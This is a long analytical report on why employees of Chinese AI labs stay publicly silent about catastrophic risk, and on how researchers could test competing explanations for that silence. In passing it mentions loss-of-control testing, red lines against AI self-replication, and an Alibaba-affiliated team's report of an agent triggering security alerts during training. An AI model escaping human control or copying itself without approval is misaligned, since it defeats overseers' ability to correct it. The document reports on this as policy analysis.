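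Wang doesn't mock the warning or look for a financial motive behind it. The *Global Times* investigation took a different approach, although both newsrooms belong to the party-state and were covering the same debate about the same companies. One possible reason is that Robinson criticised an American lab, whereas Amodei proposed measures that would restrain Chinese ones. If editors choose on that basis, they will treat a frightened American employee as honest but a frightened American chief executive as scheming, even when both describe the same danger.

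The report mentions no Chinese lab. Readers could easily conclude that recklessness is a product of American capitalism, particularly because Wang ends by noting that some American media considered the companies' new safety commitments voluntary and not legally binding. But Wang also shows Chinese readers how an employee dissents, by resigning, publishing a signed article and proposing a practical remedy, and treats the employee as a serious professional. If an Alibaba engineer later wrote that Chinese labs should also learn from aviation, the engineer could point out that Xinhua had found the idea worth reporting.

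It is unclear which effect is stronger, because there is no good evidence of how readers responded to the story, though no imitator has appeared in the two months since the coverage. Chinese media were sympathetic to Liu, but he too had criticized Anthropic most harshly. No case has yet shown how they would treat someone who said about DeepSeek what Robinson said about OpenAI.

### The same race in America

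Americans use the race in much the same way. Thompson often hears that America must slow down before it builds something it can't control, but that it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. According to Qi, House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Anthropic uses the argument too. Chhabra told senators that AI companies had a responsibility to put America's national security first.

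None of this kept American staff quiet. Five of the 18 named dissenters worked at Anthropic, probably the lab most publicly committed to beating China. Alex Zhao of OpenAI, who saw the race with China as the larger threat, still signed "Pacing the Frontier". Belief in a race evidently doesn't silence people by itself, so for it to silence staff at Chinese labs, something else about their situation would have to strengthen its effect.

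One possible explanation is that Chinese labs are behind in the AI race. Someone at the leading lab can propose slowing down while staying ahead, as Amodei's plan was designed to do. Someone at a lab that is behind can propose only slowing down alone, which would widen the gap, or a joint slowdown, which would keep the leader ahead. Eric Xu's suggestion that Chinese developers speed up until they can feel the risks makes more sense from that position.

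Another is that the advocates of caution who are best known in China are foreigners. When Evan Hubinger supported Coxon, nobody could plausibly accuse him of helping DeepSeek. A DeepSeek researcher who agreed with Coxon would be siding with a man who had just left the company that Liu distrusted most. The researcher could attack Anthropic's position on chips in the same post, but readers might remember only the agreement.

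American leaders also disagree publicly about the pace of AI development. Amodei wants to slow down, Sacks calls that regulatory capture and Johnson rejects a moratorium, so a dissenter in San Francisco is joining a dispute that powerful people are already having. Senior figures in China show far less open disagreement about a slowdown, although Zhang Peng of Zhipu signed the statement against superintelligence. If their agreement is genuine, a worried engineer has few allies. If officials enforce it, national goals matter mostly because they make dissent politically risky, and counting them as a separate cause would count the same pressure twice.

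The Pangu letter suggests that criticising a national champion need not look disloyal. Its author made accusations against Huawei, which China is largely counting on for homemade chips, but still hoped those chips would succeed. A safety critic could also appeal to patriotism by arguing that a Chinese AI agent that broke into foreign hospitals would disgrace the country and give Washington an excuse for new sanctions. Nobody at a Chinese lab is known to have made this argument.

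### Sincere suspicion and safe speech

The hostility that Irene Zhang describes seems too strong to be explained by obedience alone. Guo used careful, diplomatic language, while the commenters called Anthropic barely human. People who only wanted to avoid trouble could have stayed silent. The man in Seoul was talking casually at a conference abroad, and he was puzzled before the September quarrel began. This evidence is limited because platforms may have removed dissenting replies, and anyone who sympathised with Amodei had good reason not to join in.

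Suspicion of Anthropic is also a belief about Americans, and someone can hold it and still think AI is extremely dangerous. Liu's suspicion seems to have changed what he sees as the main danger. Someone who fears that a few companies will keep the best AI for themselves would think a slowdown that preserves Anthropic's lead makes matters worse, and would see DeepSeek's decision to give its models away as a safety measure. Engineers who share his view could be quite alarmed about AI and still see no reason to criticise their employer.

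The timing limits how much distrust can explain. According to Zhang, Chinese technologists felt a common purpose with Americans until recently. If distrust were the main reason for the silence, some of them should have spoken in 2024, when it was weaker and American staff were already signing *A Right to Warn*, but none did. A Chinese engineer's rebuttal of Amodei, translated in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, shows that some were already angry when DeepSeek first drew the world's attention, months after the first American letter. Distrust explains well why nobody at a Chinese lab publicly joined Coxon in September 2026, but it doesn't explain the previous two years well. The development goals are older and could explain the silence throughout, though the targets in AI+ give staff little reason to keep quiet about safety.

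A working agreement between the American and Chinese governments would make it easier to judge how much national rivalry contributes to the silence. After their September summit, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of incidents, though Kanchwala describes the status of both as unclear. If Beijing itself were telling Washington about dangerous failures, it would be hard to accuse an engineer of siding with a rival just for warning of one. If the labs still stayed just as quiet, national rivalry would look like a minor cause.

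## Judging whether concern goes through academic, state and company bodies instead

An engineer at a Chinese lab who thought a public warning would mostly help Anthropic could still raise the concern with a professor, an official or a manager, and perhaps many do. On this explanation, people at these labs worry about catastrophic risk and share their concerns where outsiders can't see them.

China has a growing number of bodies that deal with AI safety. They can explain the lack of public dissent from inside the labs only if lab employees are able to raise concerns through them and those concerns sometimes change decisions. The explanation fails if nearly everyone who uses these bodies works outside the labs.

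### Chen Yuli's answer

In the Huxiu essay on why China was quiet, Chen Yuli argued that America had turned the risks of AI into a public conflict, while China had handled them through administrative procedure. By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed filing with the authorities, and 435 applications or functions had registered. Chen says that filing, though not quite a licence, establishes who is responsible for a service, restrains launches and gives regulators a starting point for later supervision. Technical standards divide safety into items a company can check, such as the sources of training data and the handling of complaints. Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* similarly argues, for foreign readers, that China already has the rules American executives are asking for.

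Chen also quotes Li Yong, a former investment researcher, on why the American debate is so public. Li says the people who best understand the risks work inside the companies, so American regulators need whistleblowers, journalists, outside testers and courts to find out what the companies would rather not reveal. Chen later concedes that what Chinese companies do internally is also hard to verify, and that Chinese regulators lack information too.

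That concession weakens the argument, because if Chinese regulators can't see what happens inside the labs either, they need insiders as much as American regulators do. Filing doesn't give them insiders, since the company supplies the information. Filing also comes late, because the 2023 measures it is based on cover services offered to the public and exempt models that a company is still developing or uses only internally. The exemption covers the kind of model Jacob Coxon was afraid of, one that nobody outside had seen.

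Filing procedures could still help explain the silence by reassuring researchers. Kevin Xu found that young researchers expected the government to take care of safety, and 748 filings give them some reason to think it is doing so. If so, they are quiet because they trust the regulators, not because they are raising concerns through other bodies.

### Dialogues and institutes

The best-known academic route is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings at which senior Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements. It began in England in October 2023. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI systems, including copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction.

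Zhang Peng of Zhipu signed the Beijing statement, which makes him the clearest link between the dialogues and the six labs. Among the other prominent Chinese participants, Zhang Ya-Qin was president of Baidu until 2019, and Zhang Hongjiang was once chief executive of the software company Kingsoft. The dialogues therefore include people who understand the industry. But the organisers choose whom to invite and want eminent names, so a young employee who trains agents at a lab such as Moonshot would not be invited.

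Concordia AI, Brian Tse's organisation in Beijing, works more closely with the companies. In July 2025 it published a risk management framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute. Developers who follow it set "yellow lines" as early warnings and red lines for risks they must not accept, then test their models against both. DeepSeek may have consulted version 2.0 of the framework when it wrote its own policy, according to 数码风物志 (2026), in *DeepSeek的AI安全红线政策，符合国内的监管要求吗？*. The article is labelled as AI-generated, so the claim needs better confirmation. If it is true, outside researchers changed how a frontier lab decides what to release, which would be the academic route's biggest known success. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek pays for outside test of whether V4 Pro could escape human control*, reports that DeepSeek has also paid Concordia to test one of its models for loss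 of control and other risks, and agreed not to review, change or block the findings.

CnAISDA, the network that presents itself as China's AI safety institute, has more official weight. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents to trace the network to a small group of Chinese scientists who became concerned in the late 2010s. In 2023, the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and a statement on extinction risk, both with prominent Chinese participants, gave AI safety legitimacy in China. After Britain and America set up safety institutes, a group of internationally connected experts built a Chinese counterpart and launched it alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

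Its founding members fall into three groups:

- universities, above all Tsinghua, which supplies the network's address and telephone number;
- government-backed research centres, such as the Beijing Academy of AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory;
- research bodies under the industry ministry, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT).

The frontier companies are not part of this structure. One of the ministry's bodies, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has done little work on AI, and Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to represent industrial development against the safety specialists. They found that CnAISDA mainly speaks for China abroad and advises the government. They saw few signs that it would test models itself, though several of its members do.

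CnAISDA's leading figures have access to power. Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan advises the State Council. Singer and colleagues write that academics are among the main channels for policy ideas in China, and they see signs in a speech Xi Jinping gave in the first half of 2025 that the group may have influenced the leadership's thinking. They also suspect that the government backs CnAISDA mostly because it wants a seat in international discussions.

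Many ordinary lab staff are still doctoral students, which gives them a route to academic and state bodies that their American counterparts mostly lack. A worried intern could tell a supervisor at Tsinghua, the centre of CnAISDA, and the supervisor might know someone who advises the State Council. But the supervisor may depend on the lab for chips, and the intern would have to stay vague to avoid giving away company secrets. A report that an agent had misbehaved in a particular training run might reach the adviser only as a general remark that agents need watching.

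### Internal reports, advisers and standards

The state route, which is older than AI, includes internal reference reports, or *neican*, that give Chinese officials unpublished information and advice. Journalists at Xinhua and other state media write some of them, and universities and research institutes write others. A senior official who finds a report useful may write an instruction on it, and at many universities such an instruction helps the author's career. Professors therefore have an incentive to send warnings to officials and to keep them out of the newspapers.

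An engineer at MiniMax can't normally submit such a report but could talk to someone who can. This may already have happened. No report based on a lab employee's warning about catastrophic risk has become public, but anyone who read one would have had to keep it confidential, so outsiders would not expect to know about it.

Advisory posts, such as Gao Wen's, go to people at the top, though a founder may not need one. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, notes that Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng to comment on a draft of the government's annual work report. In principle, a DeepSeek employee could get a concern to the premier through Liang, if Liang agreed with it and chose to raise it. Few American researchers have so direct a route to their head of government.

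Standards committees are open to more people, since Chinese technology companies routinely send staff to help draft standards. The national cybersecurity standards committee also publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026, two years after the first version. Chen Yuli describes the rules in that period as moving from generated content to long-running interaction between people and AI, and then to agents with more autonomy. Standards for building agents safely and for grading companies' safety capability were in progress alongside the new framework.

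An Alibaba employee on a drafting group could get a useful test into a standard, which may prevent more harm than a post on X. But the employee is there to represent Alibaba and is more likely to work in compliance than in training. That role gives them no way to report that Alibaba's last training run went wrong. An individual can complain to the internet regulator, but has no clear protection against retaliation by their employer.

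Some evidence suggests that concern about catastrophe has reached the top of the state. Paul Triolo, who attended the World AI Conference in July 2026 for Asia Society, heard a leading safety researcher joke that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". But Alvin Graylin, writing in the same collection, reported that his contacts close to the regulators said "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. He found that people at the labs treated safety as a compliance obligation and already considered the existing rules burdensome. Loss of control was largely absent from their priorities, although some safety institutes were paying it more attention.

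Both men may be right, since scientists can persuade leaders to talk about loss of control while regulators keep checking chatbots for forbidden content. Graylin found the least concern in the labs, which counts against the idea that concern starts there and travels upwards. But he spoke mainly to people willing to meet foreign visitors, and DeepSeek has since included loss of control in its company policy.

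Graylin also came across an example of how little outsiders see. In July, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials had met major technology companies about restricting overseas access to their most capable models, including unreleased ones. Lab leaders told him they had felt no government pressure to close their models. He thought the officials might be discussing a narrower restriction, the government might be divided, or the lab leaders might not yet know about the talks. If lab leaders can be unaware of such talks, visitors can also miss discussions about safety.

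### Industry promises and DeepSeek's new policy

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of AI safety commitments. They promised to test their models for severe threats, be open about what the models can and cannot do, and create internal structures for safety. Singer finds these commitments strikingly similar to the ones Western companies made in Seoul that May. The important exception is that the companies in Seoul agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to plan what they would do on reaching them, while the Chinese text does not focus on such thresholds. It has more about data security and open-source models.

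CAICT announced the commitments, and an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry led the work. This state involvement makes the commitments more than a public relations exercise. In 2019 and 2020, the same alliance produced recommendations and a joint pledge that became the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies can therefore use the alliance to influence future regulation. But participants speak for their employers, and CAICT officials led the earlier working groups.

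DeepSeek went further on 3 December 2026, when it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek places a new model in one of three tiers by comparing it with models that others have already released.

| Tier | How the model compares in that risk area | Condition for releasing its weights |
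|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight models | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight models, but below the frontier | Analysis against red lines, strict safeguards and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval and a documented safety margin below the red lines |

A new ethics committee at DeepSeek must approve the release of weights in the top two tiers. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts when necessary. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) adds that DeepSeek must test models meant for open release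 without its website's filters, since anyone who downloads the weights can run them that way. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

Until that week, DeepSeek had no published procedure under which a safety objection could stop a release. Now a member of the model team sits on a committee that can block a release, and a worried engineer on the team could raise concerns with that member directly.

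Whether staff have a formal right to raise concerns is less clear. The fullest account of the policy is Cheng Qian's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), on the technology site Zhidongxi. Cheng writes that DeepSeek will follow public reports and research about a model after its release and take feedback from outsiders through published contact details. Neither Cheng nor the other journalists who covered the policy mention a channel for employees, an anonymous hotline or protection from retaliation. DeepSeek published only a summary, so the full policy may contain such a channel.

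The policy also has gaps where an alarmed employee would most want help. In Cheng's description, it applies to models that DeepSeek releases as open weights or offers through its website and API, so a model used only internally to speed up the company's own research would not be covered. The tiers also depend on how a model compares with the best open-weight model. Suppose a new DeepSeek model scores 70 on some measure of hacking skill and the best open-weight model scores 65. The new model is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If Alibaba then releases an open model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs approval, although it is just as good at hacking. DeepSeek could reasonably answer that its release now adds little to the danger, but that would not reassure someone who thinks the whole field is moving too fast.

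Outside rules and standards are at least as likely as pressure from worried staff to explain the policy. Chinese rules in force since December 2023 already require organisations that do ethically sensitive AI research to have an ethics committee with at least seven members, the number DeepSeek chose. The policy's four risk areas also closely match the four in the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, and both documents use the term "systemic risk". A company with users in Europe could have written such a policy on its lawyers' advice. DeepSeek has not explained how it came to write the policy, and both worried staff and lawyers may have pressed for it.

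DeepSeek's AI risk management policy is too new for anyone to tell whether it works. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, Liu Xiaojie (刘, 2026) warns that it is not yet clear whether AI companies will keep to rules they wrote themselves, especially when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

### Cases where a quiet route may have worked

A substitute for public dissent would have to carry information from people inside the labs and sometimes change a decision. The table shows whether each recorded case meets these two conditions.

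| Case | Did information come from inside a company? | Did a decision change? |
|---|---|---|
| Industry alliance's recommendations and pledge, 2019–20 | Probably, through working groups that officials led | Yes; they shaped rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Liang Wenfeng's invitation from the premier, January 2025 | Yes, from a founder | Unknown |
| CnAISDA experts' advice to leaders, 2025 | None known | Possibly, in Xi's remarks on AI risk |
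| Report on the ROME agent, Alibaba-affiliated team | Yes, from security alerts during training | No known effect on a release |
| Concordia's test for DeepSeek, 2026 | DeepSeek commissioned it, but outsiders did the testing | None known |
| DeepSeek's risk policy, December 2026 | Unknown | Yes; some releases now need approval |

The 2019–20 case comes closest to meeting both conditions, but it predates the current labs and did not concern catastrophic risk. The ROME team passed on inside information, but with its employer's approval. The evidence includes no case in which an ordinary employee warned of catastrophic risk and a Chinese lab or ministry then delayed, changed or cancelled something.

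No Chinese lab is known to have announced that it delayed a model because staff thought it dangerous. How much that absence tells us depends on how often a success would stay hidden. From outside, a model that a founder holds back after a private argument looks like one that is late. To use invented figures, suppose that an effective system of quiet influence would produce no public case 80 percent of the time, and an ineffective one would never produce any. Someone who began with even odds on the two should then put the chance that the system is effective at 44 percent, only slightly lower than before. But companies sometimes advertise their caution, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in November when they described their pauses in training. If Chinese labs would do the same, so that an effective system stayed hidden only 40 percent of the time, the estimate would fall to 29 percent.

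The American labs pose a harder problem for this explanation. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can also raise concerns privately, and on paper their routes are better, with large safety teams, published whistleblowing policies and outside testers such as METR. Yet those three companies also have the most public dissent. Insiders such as Daniel Kokotajlo typically go public only after the inside route has failed, so private routes don't normally replace public ones. They would do so in China only if they worked better than the American ones, or if people kept using them after they had failed. In the second case, something else, such as fear or a belief that public complaint is useless, would be stopping people from going public.

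One can read the Chinese record as showing effective influence that outsiders rarely see. Between 2023 and 2026, loss of control went from a concern of a few scientists to a subject in national policy, and then to one of four headings in DeepSeek's rules for releasing models. Nobody had to resign for this to happen. Someone in Beijing might reasonably ask whether this achieved more than the American letters, which attracted far more attention.

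The record also fits a less flattering account, in which senior people outside the labs voice concern and lab staff do not. Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying do not train frontier models, and the best-placed company figure in the dialogues is a chief executive. Everything they have achieved could have happened without any engineer speaking up. If so, the academic and state routes are evidence that some people in China worry about AI, but not that any of them work at a lab such as Moonshot.

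The second account fits the academic and state routes better, because their members and signatories are public and hardly any come from the labs. The company route is harder to judge because a conversation between an engineer and a founder leaves no list of participants. It is also the only route that most employees could use on an ordinary working day. It might be very effective at a firm of a few hundred people whose founder has met the premier, but it would not help an engineer who thought the founder was moving too fast.

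## Designing tests that separate the explanations

All five explanations predict that staff at Chinese labs will say little in public about catastrophic risk, so further silence barely helps distinguish them. For example, two years of silence might be 95 percent likely if fear of the state were the cause and 90 percent likely if few researchers were worried. Someone who initially thought these two explanations equally likely would then favor fear of the state by only about 51 to 49.

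The explanations' predictions differ more on things that outsiders have rarely observed. The table shows what each explanation would predict if it were the main cause. The careers and norms explanation sometimes needs two predictions, because someone afraid of losing a job would behave differently from someone who thinks catastrophe is not a researcher's concern.

| Observation | Political risk | Careers and norms | Low concern | National goals and distrust | Other channels |
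|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous views | Far more worry than people admit by name | Career fear: hidden criticism of the employer. Role norm: few firm views to hide | Little worry, named or anonymous | Worry about AI, but little support for a slowdown | Worry that people also admit to managers or professors |
| Speech after emigration | Rises once the speaker and close family are out of reach | Career fear: rises with a secure new job. Role norm: rises slowly over years abroad | Rises only if the new job brings alarming evidence | Mostly criticism of American labs and policy | Accounts of warnings once given in private |
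| Serious incident at a Chinese lab | Private alarm; public posts are few, anonymous or soon gone | Staff repair the fault and leave the rest to managers | Open worry spreads, starting with those closest to the incident | Calls for stronger Chinese standards, but not for a pause | More internal reports, then delayed or changed releases |
| Dissent on other subjects | Common on safe subjects, rare on sensitive ones or where people organise | Career fear: rare if it embarrasses the employer. Role norm: common on pay, hours and honesty | Common on whatever does bother staff | Rare where foreigners could use it against China | Also starts in private |
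| Use of internal channels | Spoken warnings, few written records | Little use | Little use beyond routine faults | Some use, with dangers described as threats to national security | Heavy use that sometimes changes decisions |

Only the row on other subjects has much evidence so far. The Pangu letter and the complaints about overtime count against a general fear of employers, but they fit the role norm and low concern equally well. To separate those two explanations, someone would have to find out what lab staff think in private.

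### How a list experiment works

People who hide a view from their employer may also hide it from a pollster. A list experiment estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without any respondent revealing their own. The researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups. One group reads, say, four harmless statements, such as "I would rather live in Hangzhou than in Beijing", and reports how many are true for them but not which ones. The other group does the same with those four statements and a sensitive fifth, such as "My company is taking risks with AI that could lead to a disaster". Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in their average counts should come from the fifth statement.

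Suppose each group has 400 people and the averages are 2.10 and 2.45. The difference of 0.35 means an estimated 35 percent hold the sensitive view. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1 in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(1/400 + 1/400), or about 0.071. The 95 percent interval is 0.35 ± 1.96 × 0.071, or roughly 21 to 49 percent.

Now suppose another 400 people answer the question directly and 15 percent agree. The 20-point gap suggests that more than half of those who hold the view conceal it. But the interval for the gap runs from about 6 to 34 points, so the survey would show that some people were hiding the view without showing how many.

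List experiments are less precise than direct questions because only half of the sample sees the sensitive statement and the harmless statements add noise to every answer. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) calculates that with 2,000 respondents, a direct question has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points and a typical list experiment has one of 4.1. The list estimate has about 14 times the variance, so a list experiment would need about 28,000 respondents to match the direct question's precision.

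The method doesn't protect respondents who report that all five statements are true, since that answer reveals the sensitive view. Researchers therefore pick harmless statements that are seldom all true of the same person. Careless respondents can also bias the estimate. Someone who picks a number at random averages 2 on a list of four and 2.5 on a list of five. If a tenth of respondents did this, a view that nobody held would seem to have 5 percent support, which matters when the view in question may be rare.

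### What the method has found in China

No one is known to have run a list experiment about AI with staff at Chinese labs. In China, researchers have mainly used the method to test whether people exaggerate their support for the government, and their findings differ considerably.

| Survey | View | Direct question | List experiment | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, face to face, national sample | Trusts the central government | 92% | 88% | 4 |
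| 2018, online, 1,602 people | Trusts the central government | 90.4% | 76.7% | 13.7 |
| 2018, same survey | Trusts local government | 72.3% | 67.0% | 5.3 |
| 2018, same survey | Supports removing the presidential term limit | 59.6% | 37.0% | 22.6 |
| 2020, online, two waves of about 2,000 people | Supports Xi Jinping's leadership | About 94% | 65–70% | 25–30 |

Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg reported a 25-point gap in 2019, also for confidence in the central government. Their online panel was younger, richer, better educated and more urban than China's population, which is a weakness in a national study but makes the respondents more like the staff of an AI lab.

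The small gap in the first survey may be due more to the interview than to the country. Respondents answered an interviewer face to face, and other people could check some of the statements, such as whether the respondent went to a sports match every week. Interviewers in such surveys have seen people count the items on their fingers. An online list offers more privacy, but far from complete privacy for someone who thinks the authorities monitor the internet.

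The 2018 results suggest that concealment depends heavily on the subject. The same people overstated their trust in local government by 5 points and their support for ending the term limit by more than four times as much. Chinese officials themselves discuss loss of control of AI, so a question about that danger might produce almost no gap. A question that asks people to accuse a named employer of recklessness could produce a larger one. The 25-point figure is not a sound estimate for either question.

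The most serious dispute is about whether gaps between direct questions and list experiments show concealment at all. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin’s popularity (still) real?*, used list experiments in Russia in 2020 and 2021 and found support for Vladimir Putin 9 to 23 percentage points lower than in direct questions. They then ran the same test on people about whom Russians had no obvious reason to lie, including Fidel Castro. In March 2021, 56 percent said directly that they supported Castro, but the estimate from the list experiment was 34 percent. When they repeated the test in 2022 with statements about daily life as the harmless list items, his support was 54 percent in direct questions and 23 percent in the list experiment.

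Respondents seem to undercount when a list gets longer, which Frye and colleagues call artificial deflation. They concluded that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested. The Chinese surveys of 2020 also used statements as harmless items, and deflation as large as in Russia could account for the whole gap in support for Xi. Researchers can't simply apply the Russian correction to China, but the Chinese figures are less reliable than they look.

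This objection applies less to one result from 2020. Asked directly, 64 percent of respondents said they would not protest against the government, and only 8 percent of that group gave fear as their reason. In list form, nearly 40 percent of all respondents agreed that fear kept them from protesting. Deflation lowers estimates, so it can't explain why the list figure is higher. Careless clicking could explain part of the difference, but only an implausible amount of it could explain most of the difference.

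Researchers also disagree about who conceals. In the 2018 survey, people with high incomes exaggerated their trust in government and people with low incomes did not. Jiang and Yang (2015), in *Lying or Believing?*, found the most concealment among the wealthy, the highly educated, frequent internet users and state employees, groups that include much of a lab's staff. An index built from other national surveys instead shows more concealment among women, older people, people outside the party and the lower and middle classes. In the 2020 surveys, wealth and urban residence made no consistent difference. An engineer's salary and degree therefore don't tell us whether to expect more concealment than average.

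Another technique measures how quickly people link the government with good or bad words. *In Government We Trust*, by Huang, Intawan and Nicholson, used it and found that the Chinese public has an intuitive trust in government that is unrelated to the trust people report. Critics reply that a computer test gives no anonymity to people who fear surveillance, and that someone who has absorbed a threat may give the approved answer very quickly. The same objections would apply to a test of how quickly a DeepSeek engineer pairs "AI" with "danger".

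### Why small labs make the method hard to use

A lab with 300 employees might yield 120 responses, or 60 in each group. With the same standard deviation as before, the interval would extend about 36 points either way, so an estimate of 35 percent would be compatible with anything from almost nobody to 71 percent holding the view. Blair and colleagues describe a double list design, in which everyone answers two lists and sees the sensitive statement in one of them. This halves the variance and would narrow the interval to about 25 points either way, which is still too wide to be useful for most purposes.

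Pooling the six labs would make it easier to reach the 800 respondents in the worked example. If the labs have 3,000 frontier staff in total, as this report has guessed, that would require a response rate of 27 percent. The result would describe the industry as a whole, but it could not distinguish Zhipu from ByteDance or show whether Chinese staff worry less than Americans. Blair and colleagues found that even with 2,000 respondents, a list experiment reliably detects a difference between two groups only if the difference exceeds 20 percentage points.

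With so few people, an ordinary anonymous question might do better. A list is worth its imprecision only if people asked directly misreport by more than 5.5 points with 1,000 respondents or, by the same formula, about 16 points with 120. Baik and Shen (2025), in *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism*, instead sort respondents by their pattern of answers across many questions and look for groups whose answers to sensitive and harmless questions don't fit together. This needs no second group, but it also works poorly on a few dozen people, and an odd pattern can come from someone who is undecided.

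The wording of the sensitive statement matters at least as much as the sample. According to Blair and colleagues, people misreport only when they have some audience in mind, think that audience could learn their answer, believe it prefers a particular answer and expect to pay for giving another. A survey of lab staff could use this to separate two of the explanations, by changing the audience that would mind:

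- "The government is not doing enough to keep AI under control" would mainly offend officials.
- "My company releases models before it understands them" would mainly offend managers.
- "I worry about AI more than my colleagues would think reasonable" would mainly embarrass the respondent in front of colleagues.

Concealment of only the first view would support the political risk explanation, while concealment of only the second would support career fear. The third statement tests for what Chen, in *Reputational Self-Censorship*, calls a precaution against sanctions from fellow citizens, which he studied in political discussions on Zhihu. An engineer might keep quiet because colleagues would laugh, without worrying about the police or future jobs. But each additional statement requires more respondents, as does a harmless placebo statement of the kind that exposed the problem in Russia. A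 survey of 800 people could probably support one sensitive statement and one placebo.

### Chinese researchers outside China

Another approach is to study people who share some of the conditions at a Chinese lab but not others. Chinese-born researchers at American labs had much the same schooling as their counterparts in Beijing but work for American employers on American models. There are many of them. Seven of the 11 researchers Meta named when it unveiled its superintelligence lab in June 2025 were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

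Researchers could already compare how often lab staff born or educated in China signed "Pacing the Frontier" with how often their colleagues did, using the 867 names in the copy that akrolsmir saved. Nobody seems to have published a count of signers by country of birth or education. If 500 of Anthropic's staff took their first degree in China and signed at the company's overall rate of 9.8 percent, about 49 of them would have signed. Chance alone would rarely bring that number below 36, so a sizeable difference in signing rates should be detectable.

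Resignations are too rare for this test. If a tenth of the staff at the three big American labs had studied in China, and they were as likely to dissent as their colleagues, there would still be a 15 percent chance that none of the 18 named dissenters had studied there. At the present rate, it would take several more years of departures to learn anything from them.

If Chinese-educated staff signed at the normal rate, that would suggest that upbringing does not stop people speaking, and that the causes lie in what changes when a person works in China, such as the state, the employer or the distance from the most advanced models. A lower rate would be harder to interpret. Some Chinese citizens in California depend on a work visa, and many have parents in China whom the authorities could visit. Some would also dislike the letter's appeal to Washington. Chinese-educated staff may also have signed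 anonymously more often than others, and the 267 anonymous signatories can't be sorted by education.

Selection into emigration is the largest confounder. People who leave may be more ambitious, more at ease in English or less content with Chinese politics than those who stay, and any of these could make them more outspoken. Who leaves also changes over time. The Carnegie Endowment found that top Chinese researchers already in America mostly stay there, but that a growing share of talented people appear never to leave China. A researcher who emigrated in 2015 may therefore be a poor guide to what a graduate who joined Moonshot in 2025 would say abroad. Comparing people from the same university and year, on the same kind of team, would remove part of the problem, but not the difference in temperament between someone who left and a classmate who stayed.

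Yao Shunyu's resignation from Anthropic is the best-known case of a Chinese researcher publicly explaining why he left an American lab. Yao, a physicist by training, joined in October 2024, resigned on 19 September 2025 and started at Google DeepMind ten days later. In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) attributes about 40 percent of the decision to strong disagreement with Anthropic's "anti-china statements", in particular its description of China as an adversarial nation. He thought most of his colleagues would disagree with that description too. He said the rest of the decision involved internal information he could not reveal.

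Yao, a Chinese researcher who was free to move to a rival, publicly criticised his employer and was still able to move. That fits the view that surroundings matter more than upbringing. What he criticised also fits the table's prediction for national goals and distrust. But this is one case, and even his unusually frank resignation statement left 60 percent of his reasons undisclosed. Those could include anything, such as a worry about safety or a quarrel over credit.

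One test is to compare staff in China with staff at the same company's overseas offices. ByteDance's Seed team, for example, has researchers in China, Singapore and the United States. If fear of the Chinese state explained the silence, staff in California should be more willing to criticise the company than staff in Beijing, especially if they are not Chinese citizens and have no family in China. If the company's own culture or contracts explained it, the offices should be about equally quiet. The comparison works only for people doing similar work, because an engineer in San Jose who improves a video filter has less to report than one in Beijing who trains agents. It also needs enough staff abroad, since a few dozen people would probably produce no dissenters over several years under either explanation.

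Former lab staff who now live abroad would be better witnesses, since they have worked inside a Chinese lab and no longer depend on it, but there may not be many of them. The Hoover Institution found that more than half of the 356 researchers named on DeepSeek's main papers had never been affiliated with an institution outside China. Most of those who trained in the United States had gone home, and how long they had stayed did not meaningfully predict whether they returned. Travel limits will keep the group small, and people who know trade secrets will remain careful wherever they live.

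Returnees can be compared with colleagues in the same lab who never left China. Both groups work under the same government and managers, but returnees have spent time in places where researchers routinely argue about catastrophic risks from AI. If returnees at DeepSeek turned out to be much more worried in private than their colleagues but just as silent in public, ignorance of the argument would seem unimportant and some barrier to speaking would seem likely. However, returnees chose to come back, and people with the strongest objections may have stayed in America.

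### Before-and-after tests

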